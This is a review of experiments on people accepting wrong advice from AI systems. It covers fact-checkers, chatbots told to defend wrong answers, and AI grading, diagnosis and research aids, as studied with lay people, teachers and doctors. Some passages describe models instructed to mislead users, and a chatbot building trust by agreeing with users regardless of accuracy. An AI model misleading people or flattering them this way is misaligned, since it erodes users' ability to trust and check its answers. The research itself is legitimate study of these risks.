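People sometimes notice that advice is poor and let it influence them anyway. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 Americans rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). After each rating, a simulated AI fact-checker gave its verdict, and participants rated the statement again. Five of the ten verdicts were planted errors, such as the claim that coughing can effectively stop a heart attack.

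The researchers divided participants into three groups. One saw only the verdicts, another saw plausible explanations written by ChatGPT, and the third saw bad explanations that were vague, irrelevant or contradictory. For example, the correct verdict that pink Himalayan salt is no healthier than table salt came with the explanation that the fact-checker had found no mention of benefits for cats.

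Of the people who saw bad explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice in their closing comments. Yet between 40% and 78% of the same group, depending on the statement, had moved towards the verdict. These figures are often weaker evidence of people following wrong advice than they seem, because the badly explained verdicts were wrong only half the time, and a move from −6 to −4 counts as a move towards a verdict of "true".

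The published results allow a comparison of right and wrong verdicts. Each figure is the share of people who moved towards the verdict, averaged across five statements.

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 55% |
| Bad explanation | 61% | 59% |
| Plausible explanation | 66% | 72% |

People moved towards wrong verdicts about as often as right ones. The comparison is rough, because the right and wrong verdicts concerned different statements, and people who already agreed with a verdict had less room to move. Far fewer people switched sides or took a side after having no opinion. About 25% did so when a wrong verdict came with a bad explanation, and 37% did when the explanation was plausible.

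The group that saw bad explanations reacted much like the group that saw none. People may have dismissed the reasoning but accepted the verdict, which can be reasonable because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. With moral advice, by contrast, Landes and colleagues found that absurd reasons moved people away from the advice.

Sergeeva and colleagues did not report how many of the people who complained about the advice also moved towards the planted errors. For most statements, the overlap could be small or even zero. But 42% of the group complained and 79% moved towards the planted error about coughing. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of the group must have done both. They may have noticed the poor quality only later, as they wrote their comments after seeing all ten verdicts.

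Sergeeva and colleagues used a model from before 2025, and newer models rarely give explanations as bad as the one about cats. The study's plausible explanations are therefore a better guide to present-day chatbots, and they were also the most misleading. Before seeing any verdict, most people were right about three of the five statements with planted errors. The majority became wrong about all three after seeing plausible explanations, about one after bad explanations, and about none after verdicts without explanations.

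### Doubting, checking and relying

Noticing an error and resisting it are therefore separate steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, make this distinction in a review of research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. They divide people's reactions into three parts:

- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
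- Verification is checking the answer against another source. A person can try this without finding the error.
- Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision.

Someone can be sceptical of an answer and still rely on it, or reject it on a hunch without checking anything. Most experiments can't distinguish between these cases. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compare look at reliance, but only six look at verification and two at scepticism. When participants rely on the advice less, researchers often infer that the participants became more sceptical.

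One of the 18 studies recorded what 77 people did while using a language model for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the model's replies. The participants who relied on the model most shared several habits, including accepting false information after hesitating over it.

People can also reject a chatbot's error without finding the right answer. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who had consulted the chatbot and received a planted error followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. With 30 seconds per puzzle, that last figure rose to 14%.

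Outside the laboratory, people often can check advice but don't. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. They found little direct research on chatbots of this kind, and none that settles whether people scrutinise them less than other sources, so it is unknown whether the customer would have been more careful with an airline employee.

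### Is it reasonable to defer to the chatbot?

People who can't know an answer may be right to accept one from a source that is usually correct. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw describes AI as "an expert across all sorts of different domains".

This defence doesn't quite fit the reasoning puzzles, because people could have checked the answers. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10p can add 10p and £1.10. The people who received payment and feedback rejected twice as many planted errors as the others, so at least some of the others could have done better.

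But checking takes effort, and a chatbot without hidden instructions will normally solve a puzzle like this one. Someone who expects it to be right nearly every time has little to gain from checking, especially without a reward. People who solve 46% of the puzzles alone have good reason to follow a chatbot they believe is competent. Participants without feedback also had no easy way to discover that this chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants who did get feedback are harder to defend, since they still followed 58% of the planted errors. But some of those errors came before they could have learned anything from the feedback, and others matched the answer they would have given anyway.

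People couldn't work out the answers to the film questions, but they could say that they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the chatbot can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that, or even which model they were using. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others, so it wasn't absurd to expect a chatbot to know such things.

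Given that expectation, answering made sense even when wrong answers cost money. People who had the chatbot and could lose money rated their confidence at 74 on average, well above the 50% needed for answering to make money on average. Their mistake was believing the chatbot, and their decision to answer was consistent with that belief.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that when a fluent answer is available, people feel they need to know less before responding. But participants were much surer of themselves, and they should have been less sure if that were the main reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell participants how often the chatbot is right about film details and see whether they start saying "I don't know" again.

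## What happens after an adviser has been wrong several times

People who use the same adviser repeatedly can learn how often it has been right. If they do, a chatbot that keeps making mistakes should soon stop misleading them. Experiments suggest that people learn this well when someone tells them the correct answers, and badly or not at all when nobody does. They may also hold errors against a machine more than against a person, although nobody has compared a chatbot with a real expert in this way.

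### Choosing the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people judge machines' mistakes more harshly than humans'. In three of the five studies, participants read eight facts about a former business student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the student had been compared with classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the student's success. In the other two studies, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers.

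Some participants first saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts beside the correct answers. Others saw a human's forecasts, both sets or neither. The researchers did not plant any errors. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would decide their bonus. The human was the participant themselves in four studies and another participant in the last, so none of the studies involved an expert.

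Human forecasts missed by 15% to 29% more than the model's in the student task and by 90% to 97% more in the airline task. In the first study, the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people chose the model significantly less often than those who had never seen its forecasts. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

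The last study, with 354 people, is the most relevant here because participants chose between the model and another participant, not between the model and their own judgement. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to come within 5 percentile points of the truth 53% of the time, and the other participant 45%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Estimates for the model were 15 points lower, at 38%, among people who had seen only its forecasts. Estimates for the other participant were 8 points lower, at 37%, among people who had seen only that person's forecasts.

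It was reasonable for participants to lose confidence in the model, because they had expected far too much of it. Their mistake was turning to a human who forecast worse. They may have been more lenient with the human because they thought the human was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But that couldn't justify their choice, because that person, another participant, had already made all the forecasts, without feedback on the ones that counted.

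These studies also made participants accept all of the advice or none of it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. People can always modify a chatbot's advice, so one bad answer may be less likely to make them stop using it.

### A chatbot that was right four times or wrong four times

In the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first four rounds established the assistant's track record. In Experiments 1 and 2, the assistant argued for the right answer in all four rounds, in two, or in none. Students learned the correct answer after each round in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive this feedback or not, and dropped the record of two right answers out of four. Half of these students received one-line hints instead of conversations.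 The assistant in the conversations was GPT-4.5, and none of the three experiments had a human adviser.

The table shows adoption rates in the fifth round, when the assistant always contradicted the student's first answer.

| | Right in all four rounds | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
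| Experiment 3, conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3, hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

When students got feedback, they followed an assistant with a perfect record far more than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment's conversations, the assistant that had always been wrong even did slightly better, though probably by chance.

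Adoption rates are much lower in Experiment 3 because students had answered the last question correctly and rated their confidence at about 95. In the first two experiments, they were unsure about the last question.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment couldn't separate the effects of feedback and payment. Jones and colleagues paid nobody for correct answers, so their results show that feedback can change how much people rely on a chatbot even when no money is at stake.

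### Feedback can also make people easier to mislead

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than gain more. The third experiment only partly fits this. Feedback was associated with lower adoption among students whose assistant had a bad record (21%, compared with 48% without feedback) but higher adoption among those whose assistant had a perfect record (67%, compared with 38%). Feedback therefore seems to have protected the first group and made the second more likely to give up a correct answer.

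One reason may be that feedback also showed the students that they could be wrong when they felt very confident. By design, half of their first answers in the four earlier rounds were wrong, even though they had been very confident about them. The design alone doesn't explain this overconfidence, since 45% of all the answers that participants gave with a confidence of 90 or more were wrong. Students who noticed their errors had good reason to doubt an answer they had rated 95, and to trust an assistant that had just been right four times.

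Students whose assistant had always been wrong received the same lesson about their own answers. They still mostly kept their answer in the last round, presumably because the assistant's record was even worse than theirs.

### Following an assistant after four errors

It is harder to see why 61% of the students in Experiment 1 followed an assistant that they knew had been wrong four times out of four. Chance accounts for part of it, and experience with other chatbots may account for more. Suppose a student has previously seen a chatbot answer ten such questions and get nine right. Adding the experiment's four rounds to that tally gives:

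- after four right answers: 13 / 14 = 93%
- after two right and two wrong: 11 / 14 = 79%
- after four wrong answers: 9 / 14 = 64%

The students' average confidence in their answer to the last question was 21 on the slider, which means they were about 60% sure. A student with that confidence should switch in all three cases, under the rule that one should switch if the adviser is more likely to be right than the student.

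This defence is weak because it treats the assistant as an ordinary chatbot that made several errors by chance. If its errors were independent, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get four questions in a row wrong only once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who saw this happen should suspect that the questions were unusually hard or that something was wrong with this particular assistant.

The students began to resist the assistant with the bad record. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first round but 35% in the fourth. The rate rose again in the fifth round, when they knew little about the question. A bad record seems to protect people mainly when they have an answer of their own.

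Distrusting the assistant with the bad record didn't seem to make students better at judging its last answer, either. The published percentages imply that in the fifth round they accepted about three-quarters of its false answers and about half of its true ones. One group had fewer than 20 students and the other about 20, so this difference may not be real.

### Rejecting an answer without distrusting the adviser

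Students without feedback noticed some of the assistant's errors. In the first four rounds of Experiment 2, they adopted its answer in 83% of disagreements when it was always right and 53% when it was always wrong. In Experiment 3, the figures were 81% and 48%. Many students therefore rejected a false answer when it contradicted something they were sure about, but they didn't rely less on the assistant afterwards.

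Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Someone who thinks "I'm fairly sure it's wrong about this one" four times has four weak reasons to doubt the assistant, but may never consider them together.

The results of Liu and colleagues' quiz are more encouraging. People who had resisted one of Claude's false answers adopted fewer of its later answers. The quiz had ten questions and paid people for accuracy, so they had more chances and more reason to notice a pattern.

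Conversation helped students tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first four rounds without feedback, students who saw only a one-line hint adopted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones when the hint disagreed with them. With conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Arguing with the assistant evidently exposed some weak arguments. But conversations also led more students to believe false answers than the hints did, because they made the assistant much more persuasive overall.

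Comparing hints with conversations also helps to explain what students learned from feedback. If a good record worked by building a relationship, it should matter much less for a one-line hint than for a conversation. A perfect record instead of a bad one raised adoption by 46 percentage points in conversations and 19 with hints, but adoption of hints started from a much lower level. A perfect record multiplied the odds of adoption by about eight in conversations and about five with hints, and this difference was not significant.

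Simple learning can therefore explain most of the result. Students with feedback learned whether "the assistant says X" was a useful clue, much as they might learn whether dark clouds mean rain, and the assistant's conversational skill added a separate advantage. Conversation may have contributed something more, since the assistant's record affected students' confidence about twice as much when they conversed with it, but this difference was barely significant (p = .049).

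### Mistaken or misleading?

When students had feedback, their opinions matched the assistant's record well. In Experiment 1, they rated how often it had said something incorrect, and the averages on a scale from 1 to 7 were 3.0 for the perfect record, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the bad one. They rated the assistant with the bad record as much less reliable than the one with the perfect record (2.5 against 4.1), although most of them had just followed its advice again.

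Students were much less sure why the assistant had been wrong. They separately rated how likely it was that the assistant had made errors and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the assistant that was always wrong in the first four rounds, the average ratings were 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions. It had in fact been instructed, because the researchers had told GPT-4.5 which answers to defend.

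It is not obvious how the students could have known whether the adviser was mistaken or trying to mislead them, because a false argument can look the same either way. But the difference affects whether people should trust the adviser on other subjects. An adviser that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be reliable about geography, but one that is trying to mislead people could be wrong about anything, and could tell the truth for a while to gain their trust.

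Without feedback, the students were only slightly more suspicious of assistants that had often been wrong. In Experiment 2, they thought the assistant with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 for both), but they didn't distinguish a mixed record from a bad one. In Experiment 3, those who talked to the bad assistant rated it as more deceptive than the good one, but not as more often incorrect. These suspicions didn't reduce how often students followed the assistant's advice in either experiment.

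### The same record from GPT-5 and from a person

In the fourth experiment, the advisers were either GPT-5 or other participants, and both kinds had the same track records. Each adviser had argued for the right answer in either all four earlier rounds or two of them, and everyone who received advice also received feedback.

The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer when it contradicted theirs. The first-round figures come from the group with a mixed record because those advisers had to argue for true and false answers at random, as the advisers in the last round did.

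| | First round | After two right and two wrong | After four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Other participants | 50% | 45% | 51% |

The gap between a perfect record and a mixed one was 35 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 6 for the human advisers, a significant difference (p = .002). This could mean that chatbots gain more from success, lose more from error, or both.

Jones and colleagues had planned to compare the last round with all the first rounds in which the adviser disagreed. That comparison isn't fair, because the adviser was defending the correct answer in 80% of those first rounds but in only about half of the last ones, which made the starting figure too high. GPT-5 started at 83%, gaining only 7 points from a perfect record and losing 28 from a mixed one, but these changes are weak evidence that people mainly punish chatbots for errors.

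GPT-5 gained 16 points after its successes and lost 19 after its errors, measured from the fairer starting point of 74%. Each change has a margin of error of roughly 15 to 18 points, so the experiment can't show which is larger. The gain was significant in one of Jones and colleagues' analyses (p = .041) but not in another (p = .098). People most likely responded to both the model's successes and its errors.

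This resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found, except that their participants turned from the model to a worse human, whereas GPT-5 with a mixed record was still at least as influential as a person with a perfect one. People may have penalized GPT-5 more than other participants for errors, but the 19-point and 5-point falls are too uncertain to establish this, and GPT-5 had more influence to lose. No human adviser had been wrong in all four rounds, so it is unknown whether people would stop following a person with a record that bad.

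Participants rated GPT-5 as more reliable after a perfect record (5.4 out of 7) than after a mixed one (4.3), but they did not rate human advisers higher for a perfect record. They had noticed the humans' success, since they thought that GPT-5 and humans with perfect records had said incorrect things about equally often. Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so rely more on its past answers to predict its next one. Or the human advisers may have lost the benefit of their good records by explaining right answers badly.

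The second explanation seems more convincing. About half of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI, so a belief that machines are consistent should have helped many of the human advisers too. Bare hints, which contained no explanation, did benefit from a perfect record in the third experiment, as one would expect if a poor explanation can do more damage than none. However, the human result is too imprecise to settle the matter, because the 6-point benefit has a margin of error of about 18 points.

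If poor explanations were the problem, a real expert should gain as much from a good record as GPT-5 did, because experts can usually explain why they were right. Experts might also lose more than lay people do by being wrong, since people expect more of experts. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Dietvorst and colleagues tested this.

### Judging an adviser without knowing the answers

Earlier research had suggested that people can recognise a good adviser without feedback. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that advisers' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. According to Jones and colleagues, participants in that research guessed the years of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Someone who doesn't know when the American constitution was signed can still tell that 1450 is absurd, and that an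 adviser who gives a range of 900 years knows very little.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. The advisers had faces and voices, but their answers came from a computer. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. Over 500 trials, the more accurate advisers had more influence, even among the half of participants who never learned the correct answers.

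The clue was how often the adviser agreed with them. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and they judge independently, then:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

People in the dot task were right about 71% of the time. They would therefore agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of trials and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also consider their own confidence, so an adviser loses more trust by contradicting an answer they are sure about than by contradicting a guess.

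This clue couldn't work in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the first four rounds, exactly half of each student's first answers were right, so a was 0.5 and the formula gives 50% whatever b is. An assistant that was always right agreed with the student as often as one that was always wrong. The students were also very confident in their right and wrong answers alike. Jones and colleagues give this as one reason for their different result. They add that a choice between two options reveals less than a numerical estimate, and that a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer.

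The experiments without feedback are therefore a severe test, but not an unrealistic one for questions that defy intuition. The students did no better than guessing on the full set, so they could have learned almost nothing about an adviser's reliability from whether it agreed with them, even if the researchers had picked questions at random. People might notice an unreliable chatbot sooner on subjects they know something about.

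In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people get to know two computer-generated advisers, one right 80% of the time and the other about 60%, and then choose between them. In a dot task without feedback, people chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time. When the questions were about the dates of historical events, they chose the more accurate one 45% of the time without feedback, which was not significantly different from chance, and 67% of the time with feedback.

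The formula suggests why. In the dot task, people had 60 trials with each adviser, and the better adviser would agree with them about five more times in total. In the history task, they had 15 questions with each adviser and were right only 59% of the time, so the better adviser would agree with them less than one extra time. People would learn even less from four conversations with a chatbot.

A more serious flaw in judging advisers by agreement is that it rewards them for sharing one's mistakes. In a later experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, people gave higher competence ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. Accuracy also affected how much people followed the advice, but less than agreement did. When Jaquiery and Yeung had people choose between an accurate adviser and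 one who tended to agree with them, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time with feedback and about half the time without it.

A chatbot that agrees with its users could therefore build a good reputation without being accurate. In the donation experiment, GPT-5.5 mostly agreed with people and earned higher trust ratings than the human advisers. Without feedback, users may notice more easily when a chatbot wrongly contradicts them than when it wrongly agrees.

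## Professionals and reviewers asked to catch errors

Most participants in the experiments described so far wanted an answer, whereas a teacher who reviews automated grades or a doctor who signs off on a computer's diagnosis is supposed to catch mistakes. These professionals also know more about their subject than a student facing a physics puzzle. The evidence suggests that expertise helps a little, but that professionals still accept many wrong answers, from people as well as from machines. It is less clear whether a duty to check helps, because none of the studies below assigned that duty at random.

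### Greek teachers and a score of five out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a deliberately wrong suggested score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested score was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggested score was too lenient. About half of the teachers read that the score came from an AI grading system, and the rest read that it came from a colleague, who was a fellow professional but not a recognised authority.

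The teachers then gave their own grade. Goulas and colleagues reported the average distance between that grade and the fair one, not the share of teachers who caught the error. Because the suggested score was always three points off, the average distance gives a rough estimate of how much of the error teachers removed.

| | Score from a colleague | Score from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 54% | 47% |
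| Too lenient | 36% | 40% |

Teachers left about half of the error in the suggested score uncorrected, although they could have found it by counting ticks. The suggestion may not explain all of the remaining error, because some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved different weights, and no group graded the work without a suggested score.

When the score was too harsh, the remaining error was 0.30 points larger under the AI label (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Goulas and colleagues describe as a 22% increase. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages, 1.38 and 1.58 points, differ by 14%.

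When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval runs from 0.63 points against the AI to 0.41 points in its favour, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores, which is surprising because the estimate for lenient scores is so imprecise.

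They suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the machine was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, even when the score was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly justify a decision they had already made. Megalokonomou puts it differently in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

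The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so it is too early to conclude that technology enthusiasts make worse reviewers. Because nobody saw a correct score, the experiment can't show whether teachers were worse at spotting the AI's errors or just more willing to accept a strict grade from it.

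### Radiologists who disliked the AI's advice

An experiment from before ChatGPT found that labelling advice as AI or human had no clear effect on professionals' decisions. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice labelled as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Human experts had prepared all the advice and had made it wrong for two patients.

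The published figures imply the following rates of correct diagnosis.

| | With right advice | With wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Other doctors | 75% | 38% | 38 points |

Radiologists were more accurate than the other doctors whatever advice they received, but the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was about as large for them. Each doctor received wrong advice on two patients. Among radiologists, 28% got both patients wrong and 28% got both right, compared with 42% and 17% of the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, so it is unclear how many of these doctors would have made mistakes anyway. Several of the X-rays showed problems in places where doctors often miss them, such as behind the heart, which made errors in the advice much harder to spot than in the fracture study with lay participants.

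Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. The other doctors showed no significant difference on either measure. This contrast is the study's best-known result, but the evidence about diagnoses is imprecise: in both groups, the 95% intervals are wide enough that the label could have changed the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about two. It is safer to conclude that radiologists' low opinion of AI did not reliably protect them from wrong advice labeled as AI.

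### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

Training in how chatbots fail might protect people from wrong advice better than a general dislike of chatbots does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial did not include a human adviser.

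Three doctors who didn't know which group they were marking scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given some recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 20. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors didn't lower scores in the other cases, the average loss in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

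The trial shows that trained doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. Part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial also doesn't show that the training failed. Without it, they might have followed even more of the errors.

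### Dermatologists and a chatbot's own mistakes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (August 2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested dermatology doctors without planting errors. They gave 46 doctors from 21 countries 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. The doctors judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and then answered again.

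The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when it was right, and doctors who were right at first gave up their answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong. Discrimination, the difference between these rates, was about 29 points. This was far better than the 1.5 points among lay people judging hotel reviews, though the task and the adviser were also different.

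The doctors' view of the citations made a large difference.

| | Follow right advice | Give up a right answer for wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 34% | 8% | 26 points |

Relying on the citations was still sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most doctors found a supporting citation, compared with 66% of the others. But a citation can seem to support a wrong answer, and then even a specialist has little reason to resist it. These figures are based on only 48 decisions in which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations at random, so doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it.

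Professionals sometimes rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing them did not improve performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

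### Reading the case for both answers

Reviewers can often predict how reliable a system is overall without knowing which of its answers are wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that put people in this position. Neither experiment included a human adviser. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew enough to answer them unaided.

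In Study 1, 192 people answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that a model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. The wrong answer was a natural error, not one the researchers had planted. Half of the participants first read two arguments by a model, one for each possible answer.

Participants got 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. On questions the model got wrong, participants were right after 72 of 192 conversations (38%). In 20 of those 72, the chatbot switched to the right answer. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced together the right answer from them, or did both.

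People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, with no detectable loss on the others. The evidence that the arguments helped them recognise errors is weak, because the arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, and this reduction did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the model's answer by about 5 without the arguments and by about 2.9 with them.

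Suppose someone initially gives the model's wrong answer a 20% chance. Multiplying the odds by 5 raises this to about 56%, so the person switches, while multiplying them by 2.9 raises it only to 42%, so the person keeps the right answer. Someone who starts at 50% and is shown a right answer ends up at 83% with the larger multiplier and 74% with the smaller, and chooses correctly either way. Reading the other side can therefore keep people from abandoning right answers just by weakening the model's influence. It should also lead some people to reject right answers they would otherwise have accepted, but the experiment may have been too small to show this.

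The benefit came from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had read the arguments (73%) and those who hadn't (69%). Recchia and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier research with weak language models as judges, which makes the result a little more credible.

### Twenty minutes of research

Reviewers had better conditions in Study 2. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to judge 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. For each question, participants gave their confidence, read an answer by GPT-4 and gave their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final judgment. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48.

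Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them on average, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group who could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer. The research had some value, because confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong.

The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes participants' accounts of these cases. A common theme was that people took the absence of a contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Wrong answers also contain true statements. Someone who confirms three of these may trust the conclusion more, even if the mistake is in a fourth step that they didn't check or couldn't follow.

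Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how good the search was. Take an answer with a 75% chance of being right, and suppose that research throws up an apparent contradiction for 5% of right answers. The other figures are also invented:

- If research exposes 80% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right to 0.7125 / (0.7125 + 0.05), or 93%.
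- If it exposes only 30%, finding nothing raises the chance to 0.7125 / (0.7125 + 0.175), or 80%.

A lay person who spends 20 minutes looking into surgery or the law of evidence is probably closer to the second case, and goes wrong by reasoning as if they were in the first. Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. That is plausible, but some of the rise may have been a reasonable response to a weak search. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare these participants with others who investigated the same claims without knowing that an AI had made them.

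Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but the lists did not raise accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Participants who saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73% or 74% correct, depending on whether they had the lists. Most scored close to the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without an AI answer also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few to show this.

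### From planted errors to real mistakes

Planted errors are often simpler than the mistakes a capable model makes. For example, the Greek teachers' score contradicted a checklist on the same screen. A strong model's remaining mistakes tend to involve difficult material and appear in otherwise sound answers, which makes them harder for a reviewer to notice. Experiments with simple errors therefore probably underestimate how often people would accept a real one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, likewise concludes that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. Experiments can also overestimate acceptance, since some experimenters choose the most tempting wrong answer or tell a model to defend it.

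Accepting a natural error may do less damage, however, because people often make the same mistake without help. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a specialised AI, which was not a chatbot. Of the 93 diagnoses that matched an error by the AI, 81 had already been wrong without it. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI.

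Experiments also contain far more errors than normal use. Every score the Greek teachers saw was wrong, as were half of the altered ChatGPT recommendations and a quarter of the advice on X-rays. CORA's natural errors affected about 12% of the doctors' decisions. People can become more careful after several mistakes, but a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct answers has less reason to look closely at the next one. A high share of errors therefore tends to make people adopt each error less often than they would in normal use.

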